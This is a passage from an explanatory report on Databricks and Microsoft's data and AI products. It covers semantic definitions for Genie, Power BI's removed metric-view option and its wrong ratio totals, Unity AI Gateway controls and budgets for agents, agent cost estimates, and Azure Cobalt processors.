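There is some evidence that software can gather useful definitions by itself. In 2025, Shkapenyuk and colleagues built a system that writes its own background notes by examining a database and its past queries. It reached the top of the BIRD ranking. People make mistakes in this work too. Rumiantsau and Fokeev report that later audits found 7 to 10% of BIRD's human-written hints were missing or wrong.

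Genie's scoring can favor a wrong definition because it is popular. If 40 analysts at the chain have copied a revenue query that ignores refunds, heavy use will raise the authority of the faulty rule. A certified definition would normally override it, but someone has to write and certify one first. Old dashboards can also keep a rule in circulation long after the finance department has changed it. Genie considers a rule's age, but it may still have to weigh a new rule that few people use against an old one that everyone uses.

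A correct definition helps only if the software uses it. Until Databricks fixed a fault in August 2026, Genie Agents did not use synonyms that customers had recorded in metric views. If the chain had listed "lost" as a synonym for "inactive" before then, Genie would not have used the synonym.

Kim and Khoeurn also point to the problem of overfitting. If a team keeps adjusting its definitions until the AI answers a list of familiar questions correctly, its answers to new questions may improve little or even get worse. The chain's analysts would need to test the definitions on questions they hadn't used to adjust them.

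### Getting people to use the answers

Employees want to ask questions about company data in ordinary language. *Can AI Agents Answer Your Data Questions?* (2026) reports that Uber's internal tool handles more than 1.2 million queries a month and that thousands of OpenAI's employees use a similar one. Both are technology companies that built their own tools, so a grocery chain may see less use. The figures also don't measure how many answers were right.

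The July release names Unilever, Electrolux and the Cincinnati Reds among thousands of Azure Databricks customers, but does not say how many use Genie or how well Genie answers questions. Usage figures from the coming months will also need some caution, because Databricks has made Genie One and Genie Agents free for users through January 2027.

Convenience may also make people less careful. In a Teams channel, Genie's reply appears among messages from colleagues, and perhaps few readers will open its sources. Gritz and colleagues imagine a sales executive asking in Teams why the company missed its target in the Southeast. An explanation of a missed target is much harder to verify than a sales total, which an analyst can check against the accounts.

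### What stronger models have changed

Models have become much better at writing database queries. Spider 2.0-Snow tests them on 547 questions designed to resemble real business work. *Argo-Bench* (Tomitsuka, Raayatsanati et al., 2026) reports that the best score rose from 23.8% at the test's release to 96.7% by September 2026. Kim and Khoeurn's system had earlier reached 94.15% using a semantic layer and Google's Gemini 3 Pro.

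These scores overstate what the models can do in a company. Two-thirds of the questions use public datasets that tutorials and textbooks describe in detail. An audit also found errors in 62.8% of the test's published reference queries, so a high score partly measures agreement with a faulty answer key.

Tomitsuka and colleagues at the data company TextQL built a harder test around a simulated food delivery business in New York. Its database has 235 tables and 7.5 billion rows, and the 210 tasks include forecasting costs and banning fraudulent accounts. The best of 14 models, Claude Opus 5.5, solved 34.8% of the tasks. The models often analyzed the wrong quantity or pursued the wrong objective, errors that a definition can sometimes prevent. But the researchers deliberately supplied no semantic layer, so the test does not measure how much one would have helped. They also left out the old and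 contradictory tables that many companies have, and consultants named this omission as the biggest difference from their customers' systems.

Stronger models have probably reduced the value of definitions where the data is clear. On the insurance questions, an ontology added 37.5 points to GPT-4's score in 2023, while the semantic layer added only 8 to 16 points for the newer models in 2026. The tidier tables account for some of that change. But Rumiantsau and Fokeev measured gains of 17 to 23 points with models of about the same generation as those dbt Labs tested. The benefit seems to depend heavily on how much a model can already work out from the tables about what a company's data means.

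A strong model could search the grocery chain's old queries, find that its analysts have used three different rules for deciding when a customer is "lost", report how many customers are lost under each rule, and recommend one. But marketing may want to reach people after a few weeks without a purchase, while finance may wait six months before writing off their future spending. The model can't find an official definition if the two departments have never agreed on one.

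## Who defines a company's numbers

Even if marketing and finance at the grocery chain agree on what makes a customer "lost", someone still has to write the rule in a form that software can apply. The chain could write it in Databricks, close to the data, or in Power BI, close to the reports. Each tool has its own format, and in April 2026 Microsoft removed an option that had let Power BI use definitions written in Databricks.

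### Two places for the same formula

Databricks' format is the metric view, an entry in Unity Catalog that names the tables to use and describes measures and dimensions. A measure is a formula, such as total revenue, and a dimension is a category for splitting or filtering it, such as region or month. Databricks introduced metric views in the summer of 2025, according to SQLBits' *Semantic Bridge*, a proposal for a conference talk.

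A metric view stores the formula, and Databricks calculates the result when someone requests it. The chain might define revenue per customer as total sales divided by the number of different loyalty cards. If an analyst requests this figure by region, Databricks adds up the sales and counts the cards in each region, then divides. If the analyst requests it by month, Databricks recalculates it from the sales records.

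Databricks' *Use metric views with external BI tools* explains that a query has to name a measure inside the MEASURE() function. A reporting tool that writes its own queries normally uses standard functions such as SUM, so it can't request a measure correctly without help.

Calculating a result from the records every time can be slow. On July 24, 2026, the day after the agreement, Databricks began letting all customers calculate common results in advance. By default, Databricks uses these stored results without checking that they are current, so a report might show yesterday's figure.

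Microsoft's format is the Power BI semantic model. It records how tables relate to one another, which columns report authors can see, and how to calculate each measure. The formulas are in DAX, Microsoft's language for such calculations. In DAX, revenue per customer could look like this:

DIVIDE(SUM(Sales[Revenue]), DISTINCTCOUNT(Sales[CardNumber]))

Most semantic models also hold a copy of the data. In DirectQuery mode, the model instead leaves the data at its source and sends a SQL query there whenever a report needs figures. Chris Webb, a Microsoft employee who has worked with the company's reporting tools for 28 years, says 35 million people view Power BI reports every month, using 20 million semantic models. Many companies that buy Databricks therefore already have formulas in Power BI.

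### The option and its removal

On March 9, 2026, Databricks released BI compatibility mode for Power BI in beta (Databricks, *March 2026*, 2026). "BI" stands for business intelligence, the industry's name for reports and dashboards. The feature was a setting in Power BI's connector to Databricks. It required the February 2026 release of Power BI Desktop or later, so Microsoft had already shipped software that could use it.

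Databricks' original manual, *Query metric views in Power BI*, describes how the option worked. A metric view appeared in Power BI as an ordinary table. When a report author dragged a measure into a chart, Power BI requested the SUM of that column. Databricks identified the column as a measure, replaced SUM with the formula from the metric view, and returned the result. The report author did not have to write any SQL.

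The option lasted less than six weeks. In an entry dated April 17, Databricks' *April 2026* (2026) states that Microsoft removed it from the connector and that reports using it "no longer function". Microsoft's documentation site carried a similar warning. Databricks kept the mode for other reporting tools, such as Tableau.

Power BI can still connect to Databricks, according to Databricks' documentation, and customers can still turn ordinary Databricks tables into Power BI semantic models. Some accounts exaggerate what happened, including one by the South Korean technology site Digital Today, which wrote that Databricks customers could not access Power BI. The grocery chain's report would have stopped working if it took its revenue figure from a metric view through the removed option, but not if it read a plain sales table and calculated revenue in DAX.

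It is less clear how much warning customers had. AtScale's *Power BI Was Built as a Client* says Microsoft gave two days' notice, but it cites no document for this, and AtScale sells a competing semantic layer. Another AtScale post, *Microsoft Held Databricks Customers Hostage. Customers Paid the Ransom. Freedom Ends It*, says there was "No deprecation period", meaning no time to prepare.

Databricks' entry does not mention notice. Microsoft's *Power BI April 2026 Feature Summary* (Murray, 2026) announced the end of an old file picker and a database driver, but did not mention the Databricks option. One customer wrote on a Microsoft forum that they had only recently seen the warning, which described the removal as already complete. Short notice is therefore plausible, but AtScale's figure of two days needs a better source.

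### A total of 30 that should be 20

The removed option could show a wrong total even when every other number in the table was right. Suppose the grocery chain has two regions. Region A earns $100 from 10 customers, and region B earns $200 from 10. Five people shop in both, so the chain has 10 + 10 − 5 = 15 different customers.

| | Revenue | Different customers | Revenue per customer |
|---|---|---|---|
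| Region A | $100 | 10 | $10 |
| Region B | $200 | 10 | $20 |
| Total from adding the regional results | | | $30 |
| Correct total | $300 | 15 | $20 |

Power BI would query Databricks for the SUM of revenue per customer in each region. Databricks would replace SUM with the proper formula and correctly return $10 and $20. Because Power BI had requested sums, which can ordinarily be added together, it would fill in the bottom row by adding the two results, without sending a second query, and show $30. To get the correct answer, $300 / 15 = $20, it would have to request that Databricks apply the formula to the whole chain.

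Other shortcuts would fail too. Averaging $10 and $20 gives $15. Dividing total revenue by the sum of the two regional customer counts also gives $15, because that sum counts five people twice. The overlap is visible only in the card numbers, and Power BI would have received only the finished ratios.

Databricks listed this problem among the option's limitations while the option was still available. It warned that grand totals might be wrong for ratios, percentages and counts of distinct customers. Plain revenue totals were safe because revenue can be added up directly.

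A report author who chose "average" instead of "sum" would also get a wrong result. Power BI would divide a SUM by a COUNT, and Databricks would replace both with the same measure, so region A's result would be 10 / 10 = 1. Databricks therefore told report authors always to choose SUM. Range sliders did not work on measures either, because the minimum and maximum came out the same.

A careful author could avoid these traps, perhaps by hiding the grand total. But a shop manager reading the report would have no reason to doubt the $30.

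### Webb's case for Microsoft

Webb argues that companies whose employees use Power BI should define their metrics in Power BI semantic models. Webb says that putting one semantic layer on top of another produces wrong results, that DAX can express the metrics companies need, and that other tools can also read Power BI's models.

The $30 total supports the point about stacked layers. Power BI's semantic model is designed to calculate the metrics itself, and so is the metric view underneath. Webb warns that subtotals and grand totals become unreliable when suppliers make SUM do something other than add, though this part of the argument does not name Databricks' option. Copying finished results into Power BI would not help, because adding up percentages from 300 shops does not give the chain's percentage.

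Databricks' manual confirms another of Webb's objections. Power BI is designed to join a table of sales to separate tables of shops, products and dates, but users of the option could not join a metric view to any other table in Power BI. They had to build the join into the metric view.

These problems occur only when there are two layers, and a Power BI report can in principle use a single layer from another company. Reports communicate with semantic models through XMLA, a protocol that Microsoft created and other companies can implement. An outside semantic layer could receive the report's DAX queries through XMLA and calculate the answers itself, including the grand total. AtScale offers such a connection.

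Webb says such products rely on a connector meant for an older Microsoft server, which Microsoft does not support for this purpose. When a reader asked whether Microsoft would open live connections to other companies' servers, Webb said no because of the work needed to support them. Outside layers behave differently and vary in maturity, Webb says, so changing Power BI to suit them could break existing features or limit advanced ones. That concern is sensible, but the $30 example does not show that every outside layer would miscalculate.

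Tableau, by comparison, can send MEASURE() to Databricks unchanged, which avoids the problems with rewritten SUMs, according to Databricks' *Use BI compatibility mode to query metric views*. A reporting tool can therefore use another company's definitions correctly if it leaves the calculation to that company's software.

DAX can express revenue per customer. Power BI applies the formula separately to each region and to the whole chain, so it gets $10 and $20 for the regions and $20 for the total. There is also some evidence that software can translate formulas from Databricks. Tabular Editor, whose software edits Power BI semantic models, offers a tool that reads a metric view's definition and converts its SQL formulas to DAX. But Tabular Editor notes that in public preview, the tool worked only from a file on the user's computer and could not fetch the definition from Databricks.

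Translation seems harder in the other direction. Snowflake's *Power BI ingestion for Semantic View Autopilot (General availability)* (2026) announced a tool that converts Power BI models into the format used by Snowflake, a Databricks competitor. The tool does not yet fully support DAX functions that compare periods, such as this month's sales with those of the same month last year. This is consistent with Webb's view that some metrics are easier to write in DAX than in SQL.

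It is also a reason to be cautious about writing everything in DAX. If the grocery chain uses hundreds of these period comparisons, it may have to rewrite many of them to use the same metrics elsewhere. Several companies have also designed languages specifically for defining metrics, and comparing DAX with those would be a tougher test than comparing it with SQL.

Other tools can read Power BI's models. Webb lists Excel and Tableau among them, and programmers can query the models in SQL or Python through Fabric. Databricks can import a Power BI file and recreate its data model as a metric view.

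All of this lets other tools use definitions written in Power BI, but the dispute is about letting Power BI use definitions written elsewhere. A company can write a formula in Power BI and use it in Tableau. If it has already written the formula in Databricks, Webb advises reproducing it in Power BI, by hand or with a conversion tool.

### The case for writing it once

Customers who want Power BI to use metric views argue that a company should write each definition once and use it everywhere. The grocery chain might calculate revenue for its weekly reports in Power BI, for employees' questions in Genie, and for a program that predicts demand for flour. If finance changes how it counts gift cards, the chain would only need to edit one shared formula. With separate formulas, it might update Power BI on Monday and the forecasting program on Thursday, and its managers would see conflicting figures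 for three days.

*Enable native Power BI integration with Databricks Metric View*, a proposal on Microsoft's Fabric forum, argues that definitions kept only in Power BI lead to duplicate formulas and fragmented access rules, and that AI systems outside Power BI can't reuse those definitions. A commenter from Sandvik, a Swedish engineering company, described the feature as badly needed. Most people who comment on such a proposal want the feature, so their comments don't show how common the demand is.

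One commenter described a government division that had prepared its data in Databricks and planned to use Power BI for reports. After the removal, the division decided to return to Tableau and Databricks' own dashboards until Microsoft provided a solution. It wanted to keep the data in Databricks so that Databricks' access rules and audit records would still apply. Calculating the measures in Power BI through DirectQuery had been too slow, and if the division had copied the data into Power BI, those controls would not have covered the copy.

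A Microsoft employee on the forum, AlexanderKornMS, objected to having several layers of definitions and argued that the definitions belong where the users are, whatever data engineers prefer. Another commenter replied that not everyone who needs the numbers uses Power BI, and pointed to agents that work across several companies' products.

Which argument is stronger depends on how a company works. If every manager at the grocery chain sees revenue only in Power BI, keeping the formula there is convenient and makes it easy to test. But the chain also wants to use Genie, and an agent ordering flour might never open a Power BI report. Keeping the formula near the data therefore makes more sense, as long as Power BI can use it without producing wrong totals.

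Power BI does not always provide a single definition, even within Microsoft's own tools. Some developers complain that they have to repeat the same DAX formulas in many small semantic models. Webb says Microsoft is working on something to help. Until then, the chain could define revenue one way in its marketing reports and another in its finance reports, with both written in Power BI.

### A commercial motive and Microsoft's denial

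The technology publication The Information reported a possible commercial motive, according to a summary in Digital Today. The option would reportedly have made it easier for Power BI customers to manage their data and build agents on Databricks without using Fabric. Microsoft would keep the Power BI customer but might lose the Fabric sale.

Shehab Amin, chief executive of the data startup LakeSail, told The Information that cutting off the connector showed where Microsoft expects the next contest between platforms. He said Microsoft has long tried to own the product where customers start their work, then sell them other products. This is an outsider's interpretation, and LakeSail also sells data software for AI agents.

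Microsoft says it acted for reliability. Webb likewise calls the decision technical and denies any plan to shut out competing tools. Webb also points out that Microsoft works closely with Databricks and Snowflake elsewhere in Fabric, as its data-sharing work with Databricks confirms.

The reliability explanation has real support, because the option could show wrong totals that people reading a report could not have spotted. But it does not fully explain how Microsoft removed the option. Databricks had documented the problem while the option was in beta. Microsoft could have left existing reports running for a few months, perhaps with a warning or without grand totals for ratios. It has not publicly explained why it needed to disable working reports, some of which may have shown only plain revenue.

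Both motives could have played a part. An engineer may have wanted to remove an unreliable feature, and a sales manager at the same company may have been glad to see it go. No published evidence shows which concern led to the decision.

Like Microsoft, SAP restricts how outside products use its software. Digital Today reports that SAP, which sells programs for accounting and other business tasks, changed its rules in April 2026 to prohibit AI systems from independently scheduling or making requests through its programming interfaces. SAP defends the change as necessary for managing a platform that many customers share.

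### Fabric IQ and the Open Semantic Interchange

Definitions have become more valuable to software companies because agents, as well as reports, need them. Microsoft's answer is Fabric IQ, the part of Fabric that describes a company's business concepts for agents. Its ontology has much the same purpose as Genie Ontology.

Companies can generate a Fabric IQ ontology from an existing Power BI semantic model, which saves work, particularly for those with years of formulas in Power BI. AtScale warns that the ontology also inherits the model's mistakes. If the chain's marketing team once wrote a definition of "lost" for a single report, an agent might later apply it to the whole business. Genie Ontology carries a similar risk when it learns from old dashboards and queries.

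AtScale also says that Fabric IQ can't link its ontology to data through DirectQuery, so companies that keep their data elsewhere have to bring it into Fabric through mirroring. It argues that they pay twice, once at the source and again for a copy in Fabric. This criticism doesn't fit Databricks well, because mirroring leaves Databricks data in place, but AtScale's warning about having to set up access rules again still applies.

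The Open Semantic Interchange, a project led by Snowflake and the software company Salesforce, is developing a common format for semantic layers to make definitions less dependent on any one product. The grocery chain could write its revenue formula in one tool, save it in this format, and load it into another. According to Digital Today, nearly 50 companies take part, including Amazon Web Services and Oracle but not Microsoft.

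Databricks has joined the project and made metric views part of the free program Apache Spark. Other companies can therefore examine and reuse the technology, which makes it easier for customers to move their definitions to another product. Databricks benefits too, because metric views become more attractive if other tools adopt them.

Webb responds that a product can be open without joining the Open Semantic Interchange. That is fair, and membership alone would not have let Power BI read a metric view. But Microsoft could support the common format without giving up DAX by letting customers import a definition and converting it to a Power BI semantic model. Power BI would still do the calculation, which would avoid the stacked layers Webb objects to.

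Even with a common format, two tools can apply the same formula but start the week on different days or count missing card numbers differently. In the two-region example, the receiving tool would have to treat revenue per customer as a ratio and recalculate it for the whole chain. If it treated the regional results as ordinary numbers, it would show $30 again.

### Publishing metric views to Power BI

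In its documentation, Databricks now tells customers to replace the removed option by publishing metric views to Power BI as semantic models. This feature is in private preview, which is normally open only to customers the supplier admits.

The feature's exact start date is unclear. In June 2026, the documentation on Microsoft's site did not mention it and suggested writing a custom query instead. Databricks' release notes for July do not list it either. The publishing instructions therefore probably appeared after the agreement, although Databricks may have been testing the feature with a few customers before then.

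Neither company has publicly linked the feature to the agreement. In their joint release, the companies promised continued integration with products such as Power BI, but that promise is too broad to show that they negotiated this particular feature. The timing alone is poor evidence of a link, because Databricks had been looking for a way to restore support since April.

Customers can now bring figures from Databricks into Power BI in several ways:

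| Method | Where the metric is calculated | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Use ordinary tables | Power BI | The chain has to write the formula again in DAX |
| Write a custom query with MEASURE() | Databricks | Somebody has to write SQL and use DirectQuery |
| Create a wrapper view | Databricks | The chain needs a view for each combination of dimensions |
| Publish the metric view as a semantic model | Probably Power BI | Only customers in the private preview can use it |

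A wrapper view is an ordinary view, or saved query, that contains the MEASURE() function. Power BI can read it like any other table, so the report author does not need to write SQL. But each view has a fixed set of dimensions, so with five dimensions to combine, such as region and month, the chain could need up to 32 views. A view by region would return $10 and $20, which Power BI could still add up to an incorrect total of $30. The chain would need another view to get the correct total.

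Publishing could avoid this problem. A Power BI semantic model normally calculates in DAX, so Databricks presumably translates the metric view's formulas into DAX, much as Tabular Editor's tool does. Power BI could then divide revenue by the number of different customers, both for each region and for the whole chain, and show $20 in the bottom row.

This approach would also partly satisfy both sides of the argument. The chain could write its formula once in Databricks, and Power BI would calculate from its own kind of semantic model, as Webb recommends. Webb says copying definitions into Power BI this way is possible and supported.

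If finance changes the gift card rule in Databricks after publication, the semantic model in Power BI has to change too. Otherwise the chain will have two definitions again, and the reports most of its managers read will use the older one. The same problem would arise if somebody edited the formula in Power BI without changing the original. A published model that copied data into Power BI would also need its own access rules.

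Customers outside the private preview must still choose among the older methods. For a few stable metrics, the grocery chain could reasonably write the formulas in both tools and compare the results every month. For hundreds of metrics, it would do better to keep the official definitions in one place and generate the other versions from them. Its tests should include a ratio with overlapping customers, since plain revenue would not reveal the error.

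## Controlling agents, models and spending

An agent that uses the correct definition of revenue may still read the payroll or request the same figure every few minutes. Databricks sells Unity AI Gateway, called Unity Gateway in its newer documentation, to deal with such problems. An AI gateway is a checkpoint between a company's agents and the models and tools they use, where the company can set limits, choose which model receives each request and record what happened.

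Suppose the grocery chain has an agent that orders flour. The sign-in system, Entra, confirms who is making a request, and the data catalog, Unity Catalog, records what that person may use. A content filter checks the text of a request or answer, and might block one that contains a customer's card number. All three could work properly while the agent looked up the same price 50,000 times in a night, which a gateway can stop because it counts requests.

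Databricks sells these functions together, so the boundaries are less clear in its products. In *Expanding agent governance with Unity Gateway*, Nasi announced that the gateway had become part of Unity Catalog. The gateway has optional content filters, called "service policies".

### One request, from sign-in to charge

A buyer at the chain asks the flour agent which shops are running low and what restocking them would cost. The agent needs a language model to plan the work, so it sends a request to the gateway. According to Databricks' *AI governance guide*, Databricks confirms the identity behind the request, then checks it against the permissions in Unity Catalog before routing the request. The agent acts on the buyer's behalf, so it can't open the payroll unless the buyer can. An agent that runs overnight without anyone asking would need its own account, and the chain would have to decide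 what that account may see.

Permissions cover tools as well as models. Many agents reach tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for such connections. According to *AI governance at Data + AI Summit 2026* (Nasi, Leone and colleagues, 2026), administrators can turn off individual tools within a connection. The chain could therefore let the agent read suppliers' prices but not place orders. A service policy can also depend on the details of a request, for example by requiring a manager's approval for any order above $5,000. Databricks describes policies written as SQL functions, which give the same result each time. Some other policies use a language model to judge the text, which is less predictable.

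The gateway then passes the request to a model. It can spread requests across several models or switch to a substitute if the first one fails, according to Databricks' *AI governance with Unity Gateway*. Programmers who use the gateway do not need a model provider's access key on their own computers, according to Databricks' *Tutorial*. This makes the controls harder to avoid, because anyone with such a key could contact the provider directly.

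The chain can also limit how much an agent or employee uses in a given period (a rate limit) and set budgets in dollars. Providers usually charge by the token, a piece of text that is often a short word or part of a longer one.

A service policy can check the model's answer too. By default, the gateway checks a long answer piece by piece as it appears on the buyer's screen, and can't remove text already shown. The chain can set the gateway to hold the whole answer until the check is complete, but then the buyer waits longer.

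The gateway records who used which model and when, and how many tokens each request took. It can also store the full requests and answers, which would help the chain investigate a bad flour order. But these records often contain confidential information, as Nasi, Leone and colleagues point out in *Unity Gateway is Generally Available*. The chain therefore has to protect them as carefully as its payroll.

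The charge depends on who supplies the model. If Databricks hosts it, the cost goes on the chain's Azure bill. If the chain connects its own account with a company such as OpenAI, that company bills it separately, and the gateway only estimates the cost from token counts and published prices. The chain can make the estimate more accurate by entering any discount it has negotiated. Microsoft said the gateway's own features were free during the beta, so new customers may want to check whether they still are.

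### Which functions are ready

The gateway was generally available by mid-August 2026, but several of its functions were not. The table shows their status in mid-November, based mainly on Databricks' *Unity Gateway release notes* (2026).

| Function | Status |
|---|---|
| Permissions for models and tools | Generally available |
| Rate limits and usage records | Generally available |
| Budgets with alerts and blocking | Generally available since July 6 |
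| Budgets that include outside providers' charges | Beta since August 28 |
| Service policies, including content filters | Beta |
| One table recording activity across all gateway services | Beta since August 21 |
| Smart Routing, which picks a model for each task | Beta since August 13, for coding agents |

In July, Microsoft and Databricks presented the gateway as a way to govern "models, agents and cost". Customers could already set permissions and budgets then, but rules about what an agent may do in a particular case were still in beta four months later. The chain could use permissions to keep the flour agent away from the payroll, but it would need the beta rules to require approval for large orders.

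### Two control systems in one company

Microsoft has competing tools. Agent 365 helps companies track and manage their agents, Foundry has controls for the AI applications that developers build there, and Purview protects data. At its Ignite conference in November 2026, Microsoft added a standalone Azure AI Gateway. It also extended its controls on agents' identity, behavior and cost across Azure, Foundry, Entra and its security product Defender, according to InfoQ's *Recap of Microsoft Ignite 2026* (2026).

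A gateway controls only the requests that pass through it. Which company's tools can see an agent therefore depends mainly on where the agent runs and where it sends its requests. For four agents at the grocery chain, the likely division is:

| Agent | What Databricks can see | What Microsoft can see |
|---|---|---|
| Genie, answering a question in Teams | Genie's model calls and queries | The message and the employee's sign-in |
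| A Copilot Studio agent that consults Genie | The part of the task that Genie handles | The agent and its other steps |
| A coding agent connected to Unity AI Gateway | Its model calls and its use of connected tools | The sign-in, and the model calls if the model runs in Foundry |
| An agent using a programmer's private key | Nothing | Nothing, unless other security software detects it |

The agent with the private key may be the most worrying, and the chain would not find it by buying a second gateway. It would have to block direct connections from its network to model providers, or find the charges on employees' expense claims.

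Identity is the best established of the information shared between the two systems, because Azure Databricks already uses Entra for sign-in. They can also share spending data, since Databricks' gateway can count the use of models in Microsoft's Foundry toward a budget, but this function is in beta and covers only calls that go through the gateway. Databricks also stores its activity records in OpenTelemetry, an open format that many monitoring products can read, so the chain could combine them with Microsoft's records, though it would have to do that work itself.

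There is less evidence that rules carry over. It is unclear from the July release whether a rule set in Purview or Foundry also applies in Databricks. In June, Nasi and colleagues named ten security companies and four identity companies whose products would connect to the gateway, including CrowdStrike and Okta but not Microsoft, though the list may not have been complete. If the chain forbids agents to send card numbers to outside models, it should plan to write the rule in both Microsoft's tools and Databricks, and test it in each.

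If a request goes through both gateways, a spending limit set in one might have no effect. For example, if Microsoft's gateway refuses a request because the marketing department has used up its allowance, Databricks' gateway might treat the refusal as a fault and send the request to a substitute model, depending on the settings. Reports from the two gateways could also count the same spending twice. It would be simpler to assign each agent to one gateway, usually that of the platform it runs on, and add up the two sets of costs separately.

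### When control, choice and cost conflict

The companies promise "cost efficiency, control and choice". Cost efficiency means doing the same work for less money, control concerns who may do what, and choice concerns which models a company can use. Nasi and colleagues use "choice" to mean the freedom to change models, AI tools and their suppliers.

Controls on which models people can use can make it harder to save money. Smart Routing needs a list of models to choose from, and the user must have permission for all of them. If a single permission is missing, the request fails, according to Databricks. A company that limits each programmer to two or three models can't use the feature until it loosens those limits or shortens the list. Companies can also exclude models by country of origin. If the grocery chain excluded Chinese models, it would lose DeepSeek's, which Databricks advertises as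 cost-efficient.

The more models a company can choose from, the more work it is to control their use. Databricks added nine models to the gateway in September 2026 alone. Someone at the chain would have to decide who may use each one and for what, or write a general rule and accept that it will sometimes be wrong.

Having many models to choose from can also raise costs. Databricks observes that many programmers pick the most capable model at its highest setting. A strict spending cap would limit the expense, but Databricks argues that such caps hold back productivity and offers Smart Routing as an alternative. It sells both spending caps and Smart Routing, and a company with many programmers will probably need both.

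### What 2,000 questions a day might cost

The prices in this example are invented. Suppose employees at the chain ask an agent 2,000 questions a day. The agent makes 10 model calls per question, and each call uses 10,000 tokens:

2,000 × 10 × 10,000 = 200 million tokens a day

At $5 per million tokens, the chain pays $1,000 a day. If it sends 80% of the questions to a model that costs $0.50 per million, the daily cost becomes:

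(160 × $0.50) + (40 × $5) = $80 + $200 = $280

The cheaper model will probably fail more often. Suppose it fails on a quarter of its 1,600 questions, and the agent repeats those 400 with the expensive model at 50 cents each. That raises the total by $200 to $480, still less than half the original cost. The saving would disappear only if the cheaper model failed on 90% of its questions.

This calculation assumes that someone or something detects each failure. If the cheaper model gives 80 more wrong answers a day than the expensive one would, and employees act on them before anyone notices, an average cost of $9 per error cancels the $720 saving. That is ten minutes of work for someone who costs the chain $54 an hour. A bad flour order could cost far more.

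The cheaper model may also take more steps, and costs can rise faster than the number of steps because agents often resend the whole conversation with every call. If the first call uses 2,000 tokens and each later call adds another 2,000, a task with 10 calls uses 110,000 tokens and one with 20 calls uses 420,000. At the prices above, a cheap model that needed 33 calls would cost slightly more than an expensive one that needed 10. The difference is often smaller because many providers charge less for text they have recently processed.

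Databricks similarly found that the cost of using a coding agent depends on both the model and the harness, the software that runs the agent and decides what to send to the model. It tested agents on its own programming work and measured how much text each one sent back to the model during a task.

The chain's developers would also need to write their own rule for which questions go to the cheaper model, perhaps sending simple price lookups there and unusual orders to the more expensive one. Smart Routing works only with coding agents, so it would not do this for the chain's flour agent. Splitting traffic by a fixed percentage would send some hard questions to the cheaper model and some easy ones to the more expensive model.

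### Budgets and runaway agents

Agents can also waste money by accident. In *Introducing AI spend controls with Unity Gateway*, Stumpf gives the example of a retry loop, in which a program keeps repeating a failed request. Databricks says one such loop can use up a month's budget in an afternoon, and recommends separate limits for accidents and for ordinary monthly spending. Since November 12, customers have been able to set a daily limit for each user as well as a monthly one. With a limit of $25 a day, a loop would stop at roughly $25 and leave most of the month's allowance.

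Spending might not stop at exactly $25. Nasi and colleagues advertise "hard spend caps", but Databricks' *Set budgets and spend limits for Unity Gateway* says that blocking relies on an estimate of current spending, and that requests already in progress continue when a user reaches the limit. Databricks tells customers not to treat a budget as an absolute cap on the final bill, and accepts no responsibility for spending above it. Microsoft's *Create and monitor budgets* contains the same warning for Azure Databricks.

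Budgets also exclude provisioned throughput, which is model capacity reserved in advance, and requests that bypass the gateway. An approximate limit is still far better than discovering a loop when the bill arrives.

Blocking can also cause damage. If the whole chain shares a monthly limit and reaches it on the 24th, the agent that orders flour may stop working until the 1st unless an administrator raises the limit. A careful chain would send warnings at lower amounts and give that agent a separate budget.

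### What agents cost customers and Databricks

Nasi and colleagues report that Databricks' customers put more than a quadrillion (a million billion) tokens through the gateway in a year. Zepto, an Indian grocery delivery company, sends more than 100 billion a month through it, at least 16 times as many as the grocery chain in the example. Neither figure shows what customers paid, because prices vary widely between models.

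The evidence on savings comes mostly from Databricks. In its internal tests, Smart Routing reduced the cost per task by more than 30% while matching the quality of the leading models. The tests covered coding, where software can often check whether an answer works, so the saving may not carry over to questions about lost customers. In November, Databricks changed the feature to route only the smaller tasks an agent hands to its helpers, and no longer the user's first request. Nine in ten routing decisions now take 2 seconds or less, compared with 9 seconds or less before.

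Databricks advertises savings of about 50% from cheaper models, 30% from Smart Routing, 10% from spending controls and 10% from sending models less text. These percentages can't be added together, because each saving applies only to what remains after the others. Combined, they would reduce a $1,000 bill to about $284. The actual bill would probably be higher, because Smart Routing saves money partly by choosing cheaper models, so those two savings overlap.

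Databricks has the same problem. Thousands of its engineers use coding agents every day, and spending on them has become one of the fastest-growing items in its research and development budget. The company has not published the amount.

Selling AI is also less profitable than selling most other software. In June, *The AGI moment?* (Albertson, 2026) reported that Databricks' margins, the share of revenue left after costs, were shrinking. It cited a remark by Ghodsi to CNBC but gave no figure. Supplying ordinary software to one more customer costs little, but every question to an AI model uses computing power, and Databricks presumably has to pay companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI when customers use those companies' models.

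A company's profit can rise while its margin falls. For example, a hypothetical company that sells $100 of software at a cost of $20 has a margin of 80%. If it also sells $50 of AI use that costs it $45, its profit rises from $80 to $85, but its margin falls to 57%. The report of shrinking margins is therefore compatible with a healthy business, and outsiders can't tell how serious the problem is without figures.

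Databricks' pricing of Genie suggests it is willing to accept some of this pressure to win users. On July 8, it began charging for Genie use beyond a free monthly allowance worth about $10.50. A week later, it suspended these charges for everything except Genie Code, its assistant for programmers. Databricks presumably still pays for the models behind the free products. Cheaper processors could reduce the cost of running the rest of its platform but would not lower the prices model companies charge it.

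## Databricks' own workloads and Microsoft's Cobalt processors

Databricks has agreed to make wider use of Azure Cobalt, Microsoft's central processing unit (CPU). A CPU is the general-purpose chip that runs most programs on any computer. Azure also rents out machines with Intel and AMD CPUs. Large AI models mostly run instead on graphics chips or special accelerators, which do huge numbers of simple calculations at once. Microsoft also designs accelerators, under the name Maia.

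CPUs suit work that involves many different steps. To analyze the grocery chain's sales, Azure Databricks has to fetch files from storage, decompress them, drop the rows it doesn't need, match sales to shops and add up the results. All of this usually runs on CPUs, and so does much of an agent's work. The flour agent's language model probably runs on an accelerator, but its database queries and price lookups run on CPUs. *Ignite 2026* (Kishan, 2026) describes the same division of work in Azure. CPUs can also run small AI models. The advertising company InMobi gets about 50,000 predictions a second from a 32-core Cobalt 200 machine, according to *Azure Cobalt 200* (Spcnet.it, 2026).

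A faster CPU therefore speeds up only part of an agent's task. If the flour agent waits 20 seconds for its model and spends 10 seconds on queries, a processor that is 50% faster cuts the query time to 6.7 seconds. The whole task then takes 26.7 seconds instead of 30, or 11% less.

### Why Microsoft designs its own

Microsoft bases Cobalt on Neoverse, a set of processor cores and connections from Arm, and adds parts of its own. According to heise online's *Azure Cobalt 200*, Amazon has a similar line of processors called Graviton, and Google has one called Axion.

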